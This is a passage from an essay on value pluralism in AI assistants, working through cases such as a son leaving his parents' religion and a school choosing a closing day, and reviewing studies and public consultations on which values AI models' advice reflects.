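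An assistant can give him control without encouraging him to go. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a good assistant would find out what he values. Through an interview like Klingefjord's, it might learn that he mainly wants to stop pretending. He could then tell his parents that he no longer believes and still come home for dinner every week. An objective-list theorist could support this advice, because the son loses little by giving up worship he doesn't believe in and may stay close to his parents. If they might become violent, he needs a safe place to stay before he tells them.

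The parents could reasonably reject a rule that let the assistant mock their religion or invent stories about it, and he could reasonably reject one that let the assistant hide the fact that people leave or the names of organisations that help them. Both objections support the same standard of honesty. But a contractualist can't settle the matter just by asking who objects most strongly, because the parents may be as distressed by his leaving as he would be by staying.

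### A decision that binds three communities

People can often avoid disagreement about values by using different assistants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say little is lost by doing so when one person's assistant hardly affects anyone else. This approach doesn't work when the same decision applies to everyone.

Suppose a district has one school, which opens six days a week, and the council asks an AI system which day the school should close. Christian families (80%) want Sunday, Muslim families (10%) want Friday, and Jewish families (10%) want Saturday. LaCroix distinguishes the people a system acts for, here the council, from the people it affects, here the families, and notes that a system can be accurate and transparent and still serve one group at another's expense.

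Steering can't help, because someone would still have to decide whose setting to use. Presenting the range of views would inform the council but wouldn't decide anything, and matching the population would amount to a lottery with an 80% chance of choosing Sunday.

Asking for reasons is much more useful. Muslim families may need only an hour or two at midday on Friday for communal prayer. Jewish families who keep the Sabbath can't let their children write on Saturday, so the children would miss a whole day of school each week. Many Christian families want to go to church on Sunday morning. The school could therefore close on Saturday, take a long break on Friday and open late on Sunday. Counting votes for the three days would not produce this plan. The plan would still not satisfy Christians who believe that all of Sunday should be a day of rest.

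Now suppose that closing on Sunday is worth 1 to Christian families, 0.4 to Muslim families and 0 to Jewish families, while the plan is worth 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Closing on Sunday has the higher average per family, 0.84 against 0.66. Maximin selects the plan, because its lowest value is 0.6 and Sunday's is 0.

Contractualists have to choose between these answers too. One of their tests is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they are. The economist John Harsanyi thought a chooser behind the veil should assume she is equally likely to be anyone and maximise average utility, so she would pick Sunday. A more cautious chooser, like Rawls's, would worry about turning out to be Jewish and pick the plan. People behind the veil can't favour themselves, but they still have to decide how much risk to accept.

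Another option is to ask what the communities would agree to if they negotiated. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could follow such hypothetical agreements when nobody has reached a real one. The result depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the school already closes on Sunday, the Christian families don't need to give anything up. The method therefore requires a fair starting point, and the communities may disagree about what that is.

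Each community could also open its own school, as the idea of forking and exiting suggests. Everyone would then get the right day, but the two smaller communities might not have enough children to fill a school, and children from different communities would no longer grow up together. Someone who counts community as a welfare good might consider this separation a large loss, or might think the district would finally have three real communities.

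Kazeev and Phan's floor is of little help here. It would stop the system from inventing enrolment figures to favour one community, but it would permit any day of the week.

### Whether a floor is itself a list of goods

One objection to the floor is that accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness are also values, and people in some cultures give them less weight than others do. Kazeev and Phan admit that their defence comes from a particular tradition. They reply that each value can be judged by something other than popular opinion: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably. They add that the four values help with almost any goal, much like Rawls's primary goods.

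The floor still isn't neutral. In some families, relatives hide a fatal diagnosis from a grandmother to spare her. They give peace of mind more weight than knowledge, and an assistant with this floor couldn't help them by telling her she is getting better. But the floor is a rule about how the assistant behaves, not a claim about what is good for her. Her relatives could think a loving lie is sometimes right and still want a machine used by millions of strangers never to lie. So people with different lists of welfare goods might well agree on the floor.

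A more serious problem is that the floor is too low to do what Kazeev and Phan want. They cite surveys showing majority support in several Muslim-majority countries for penalties that include death for leaving Islam, and conclude that on such questions "there is no neutral pluralistic middle option". This seems right, since a system must either go along with the penalty or reject it. But none of the floor's four items clearly rules the penalty out. A state could publish the law and apply it predictably to everyone, and a system could describe and defend it without saying anything false.

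Kazeev and Phan can reply that respect for the rule of law doesn't require obedience to every statute, and that AI systems would keep their other safety rules against answers that are lawful but harmful. Those rules would protect the son if he lived in such a country. But they depend on the view that it is bad for a person to die or to live in fear for his beliefs. A few people reject even this short list of harms. It would be better to include it openly in the floor, where people can challenge it, as Kazeev and Phan recommend for the rest.

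### Neutrality between lists of goods

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that no one can align an AI system from a neutral standpoint. Their own proposal protects liberty and pluralism, and they acknowledge that some cultures reject values such as individual agency. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour an assistant that respects the user's autonomy, but someone who thinks elders should make the big decisions might dislike that. Even Edelman and colleagues, who say most about leaving the content of values open, exclude anything a person values only as a means to something else.

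No assistant can be neutral in the sense of having the same effect on every way of life. If it gives the son honest information about leaving, more people will probably leave, and a community that depends on their not knowing will shrink. But developers can be neutral in another sense, by not basing their choice of rules on a belief that one list of goods is correct. For example, they can defend honesty to the parents and the son without saying whether worship is good for anyone.

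That kind of neutrality is worth having, but it isn't enough when a user asks for an opinion. If the woman says, "I've heard both sides, so what would you do?", the assistant can decline, answer from a perspective she has chosen, or give its own view. Declining respects people who disagree about the good life, though it may be little help to someone who has nobody else to ask. Answering from her chosen perspective is usually better, as long as the assistant tells her which perspective it is using and lets her change it. If it gives its own view, it should say which goods it is weighing and admit that sensible people would weigh them differently.

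## What current AI models and public consultations show

An assistant that gives its own view of someone's choice has to weigh goods against each other, even if nobody decided what the weights should be. Researchers have studied what values AI models' answers reflect, and several organisations have asked the public how models should behave. Hardly any of this work directly measures how much weight models give to family, religion or community.

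### A benchmark that includes faith

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which comes closest to scoring AI models against a list of goods. The benchmark adds "faith and spirituality" to VanderWeele's six domains, and the paper tested 28 models on its 1,229 questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models averaged 81 for finance, their best dimension, and 35 for faith, their worst.

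The choice of list has a large effect on the results. A model's overall score is the geometric mean of its seven scores (the seventh root of their product), so one low score lowers it sharply. The top model, OpenAI's o3, scored 87 for character, 79 for relationships, 43 for faith, 88 for finance, 68 for happiness, 66 for meaning and 83 for health. Its overall score was 72, but the same answers would have scored about 78 if faith had not been on the list.

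Most of the researchers work for Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other religious organisations, or for the AI firm Valkyrie Intelligence. People from Biblica, a Bible publisher, also contributed. The researchers added faith partly because research by the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture, showed that people with ties to an active church tend to do better in other areas of life. This supports calling church a pathway to flourishing, as VanderWeele does, but it is a poor reason to score faith separately, since the other six dimensions already include those benefits. The researchers' better reason is that many believers consider communion with God part of flourishing.

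More than three-quarters of the questions have a correct answer, and many come from existing exams. The rest ask for advice or opinions. Other AI models, including GPT-4o mini, judge those answers while playing the part of an expert in each dimension. The faith judge also marks answers to questions about other topics if it considers them relevant to faith. Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of three parts, which for o3 looked like this:

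| Dimension | Questions with a correct answer | Open questions on the topic | Open questions on other topics | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 74 | 43 | 25 | 43 |
| Relationships | 69 | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| Finance | 94 | 89 | 80 | 88 |

o3's worst marks for faith came from answers to questions that weren't mainly about faith. Some believers would want an adviser to bring up God when they ask about their savings, but many other people would find it intrusive. A low mark for faith may therefore reflect disagreement about how an adviser should behave.

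The factual questions on finance were much easier for models than those on world religions, with average scores of 90 and 53, so the gap between 35 and 81 also doesn't show that models value money more than faith. A model could answer every question about world religions correctly and still never consider the woman's congregation.

Hilliard and colleagues say they don't address whether their dimensions apply equally well in other cultures. They also ran each model only once, and newer models have since replaced all 28. A newer model would probably do better on the factual questions, but there is no obvious reason it would mention God more often.

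### Placing models on a map of national values

A more common method is to give a model a survey and see which country's answers are closest to the model's. Many researchers use the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two scales based on ten questions from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values and covers religion, obedience and national pride. The other runs from survival to self-expression values, roughly from concern with security to concern with tolerance and participation.

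Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried this with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all landed in its self-expression half, which fits earlier findings that models resemble Western, English-speaking countries. But on the scale that includes religion, six were on the secular side and four on the traditional side. This is a reason to doubt that all models share a secular outlook, though several of the twelve were small and fairly old.

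The models' positions on the map are also unreliable. When Nguyen and Ahmad reworded the instructions in neutral, friendly and combative tones, one model moved 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the variation from rewording and chance was larger than the typical difference between models. A finding that a model "is Dutch" is therefore less reliable if the researchers phrased the questions only one way.

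Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, studied Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic, which trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles. Pourdavood chose 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries disagree and compared the model's answers with the averages for 90 countries. The closest match was Germany, with a correlation of 0.86. The United States came fourteenth, at 0.77, and Libya last, at 0.28.

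On most questions, Claude's answer lay outside the range of national averages. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a national average combines people who disagree and so rarely reaches the end of a scale. Anyone who picks "always justifiable" will be more extreme than every country's average. It would be fairer to compare Claude with individual respondents, many of whom presumably gave the same answers.

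The survey also can't show whether Claude undervalues family, one of the goods that critics say Western lists neglect. Pourdavood sensibly left out questions that get similar answers everywhere, such as how important family is, because they would not help to place Claude among the countries.

Predicting what people in a country value is a different task from answering for oneself. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer the map's questions. The models generally put countries close to their latest surveyed positions, but the estimates were several years out of date. When a country's values had shifted and then reversed direction, the models rarely reproduced the reversal. The estimates are still accurate enough to suggest that ignorance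 of national averages is not the main problem. A model can correctly predict that most Nigerians consider religion very important and still give a Nigerian user advice that ignores religion.

### How models advise people

Pourdavood therefore also rewrote each survey question as a request for advice. For example, a question about homosexuality became a message from a parent whose son had just come out and whose grandparents wanted him told that it was wrong. A second set of requests began by naming one of twelve countries, in a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Nigeria". Claude's tone varied a little with the country, but the positions behind its advice hardly changed.

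This may be less of a failing than it seems, because a user's country is weak evidence of what she believes. An adviser who assumed that every Nigerian wanted religious advice would be stereotyping. It would be more worrying if Claude gave the same advice to someone who had described her faith and family at length, but Pourdavood did not test this.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, which closely resembles the case of the woman with the job offer, an eldest child has a great opportunity abroad but has ageing parents who need help. The prompts covered ten countries and seven languages, and two other AI models rated the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values, which were scored using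 the World Values Survey. The gap was 1.85 points in Nigeria, while in Japan the advice was less individualist than local values.

These comparisons don't look trustworthy, because the survey questions don't match their labels. Jeripity Venkata uses question 45 to measure attitudes to divorce and question 71 to measure deference to authority. In the wave of the survey he cites, question 45 is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and question 71 is about how much confidence people have in their government. The score for the dilemma about ageing parents uses question 31, labelled "obedience", but that question is about whether men make better business executives than women.

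The ratings of the advice don't depend on the survey. One of the judges gave the answers an average of about 4.6 out of 5 for autonomy, so the models seem to present most dilemmas as a matter of personal choice. That is some evidence of an individualist style, though it comes from only ten prompts and an AI judge. The meaning of the same judge's average for family, 2.77, is unclear. The instructions define 1 as collectivist and 5 as individualist, which would make 2.77 slightly favourable to family, but Jeripity Venkata takes it to mean that the models play down family duty.

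Anthropic has studied real conversations on a much larger scale. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) identified 3,307 values in the answers of earlier Claude models. For Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, researchers grouped these into 339 and looked for them in 309,815 conversations in which users had set a subjective task. The conversations covered three models and twenty languages. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, then looked for values that tended to occur together. They found four scales:

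- deference to the user, or caution about harm
- warmth, or rigour
- depth, or brevity
- candour about uncertainty, or a focus on getting the task done

Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. Similarly, the woman who plans to move abroad might get more encouragement if she described her plan in Arabic than in English, but she might get the same extra encouragement for a plan to stay.

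None of the four scales is about family, religion or community. They describe Claude's manner more than its view of a good life. As The Decoder points out, they account for only 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments, and a Claude model assigned the labels. The other 85% could include differences in how much Claude's answers emphasise family. Anthropic does not yet know why the languages differ or how much of the difference users would want.

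### Similar answers everywhere

If models give people in different countries much the same answers, they may leave out whatever is distinctive about each place. Wu and Piper (2026) tested this in *Lessons Without Borders?* by asking for the morals of stories. One reader of a fable about a hard-working ant might conclude that work pays off, while another might conclude that those with plenty should share. The study translated plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, into all 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, 588 in total, and seven AI models wrote morals for the same summaries.

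The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced were closer in meaning to people's morals than people's were to each other, but the models' morals varied much less between languages than people's did. The models also drew more often on widely shared values such as security and benevolence, and relatively less on rarer ones such as power, achievement and pleasure. Because they underused achievement, this pattern doesn't look like a bias towards Western ambition.

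Among humans, morals from two people who shared a language were only slightly more similar than morals from two people who didn't (0.43 against 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical), and the difference could be due to chance. Most of the variety that the models failed to reproduce was therefore between individuals.

When Wu and Piper asked readers to choose between morals, they preferred GPT-4o's to those written by people, including people from the readers' own country. This matters because developers train reward models on this kind of choice. If readers always prefer the polished, general answer, developers won't learn from those choices that the range of answers has shrunk.

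Models also favour some countries as examples. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, gave eight models 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages, such as "What values shape family life in region/place?", and told them to choose the place themselves. The models most often chose a country where people speak the language of the question. Among the other countries, Japan came first for five models and the United States for two, and the two countries tied for first in the remaining model.

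This study measures which countries are prominent in models' answers, but not which goods those answers describe. A model that keeps choosing Japan might describe Japanese families or Japanese trains. The study's most useful result is that in OLMo, a family of open models, the concentration on a few countries increased sharply when developers trained the models on examples of good answers, before any training on preferences. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the data, with explicit references to culture becoming much rarer in the later stages of training. If this scarcity causes the concentration, recruiting more diverse raters at the end of training would help less than one might hope.

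### Asking the public

Several projects have tried to collect views from a wider range of people:

| Project | Who took part | What they did | What changed in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023) | about 1,000 Americans | proposed principles for an AI system and voted on them | Anthropic trained a test model on the result |
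| PRISM (Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, 2024) | 1,500 people from 75 countries | rated answers in 8,011 conversations with 21 models | nothing directly; the data are public |
| Global Dialogues (Collective Intelligence Project, since 2024) | about 1,000 people from many countries in each round | answered questions about AI and voted on each other's answers | nothing directly; the results are public |
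| Community Alignment (Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025) | 15,000 people in five countries for the first study | chose between answers that reflected different values | in experiments, models learned varied preferences better |
| Collective alignment survey (OpenAI, 2025) | more than 1,000 people worldwide | ranked answers to disputed questions | OpenAI revised parts of its written rules for models |

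The Americans who voted on principles agreed about most of them, and roughly half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. But the organisers kept only statements that had support across the groups of voters, so they dropped one that AI should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because the groups disagreed about it. Looking for consensus is a reasonable way to write rules that everybody has to live under, but it removes the statements about how a model should weigh goods when they conflict.

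Pourdavood reports that the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's. The choice of principles had a real effect on the model, but this isn't evidence about family or religion. The public's principles also came only from Americans, so we can't infer from them what people in Bangladesh would have proposed.

OpenAI's participants mostly agreed with its written rules too. Where they disagreed, the company adopted some changes and turned down or postponed others. To its credit, it was open about this, but the survey was only advisory.

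Two datasets give more reason to expect disagreement. In PRISM, Kirk and her colleagues found that the ranking of models depended on whom they sampled. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and their colleagues surveyed people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 models. Better recruitment can't solve this problem, because if a model offers the woman four answers that all tell her to follow her own goals, raters who would have told her to stay near her parents can't pick that advice. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write answers that differed in their values, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons.

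The Global Dialogues reach more countries than most of these projects, but like the others they are mainly about how AI should behave and what people expect from it. The consultations are therefore more useful for writing rules that people with different lists could share than for finding the right weights.

### How to test for underweighting

None of this work shows that current models give family, religion or community too little weight. The faith scores mix knowledge with style, the value maps leave out most of family life, and the ratings of advice come from too few prompts. It is reasonable to suspect that models lean towards personal choice, but that need not mean they undervalue family. An adviser can stress that the choice is the woman's and still tell her she would be happier near her parents.

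A better test would vary what is at stake and see when the advice changes. Researchers could write several hundred versions of the woman's question that differ in how much more she would earn, how often she could visit her parents, whether they are well, and whether the new job is near a congregation like hers. They would ask the model which choice would be better for her in each version. They would put the same versions to people in her country, including some who worship regularly and some who don't, and ask separately what she owes her parents.

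Suppose that moving would cut her visits to her family from once a week to twice a year. If the model starts to favour the move at a raise of $10,000, and most people in her country favour it only at $30,000, the model gives family less weight relative to money than they do. The researchers could repeat this with the congregation, keeping her friends and family visits fixed, to see whether the model gives worship any weight apart from the company it provides. For community, they could vary how well she knows her neighbours. They would also need to test several wordings of every version, since tone alone can change a model's answers.

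*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes a dataset in which participants answer 45 questions about values twice, once for themselves and once for most people in their culture. The two sets of answers need to be kept separate because a model could match what Nigerians think other Nigerians want for the woman and still be wrong about what most of them would tell her.
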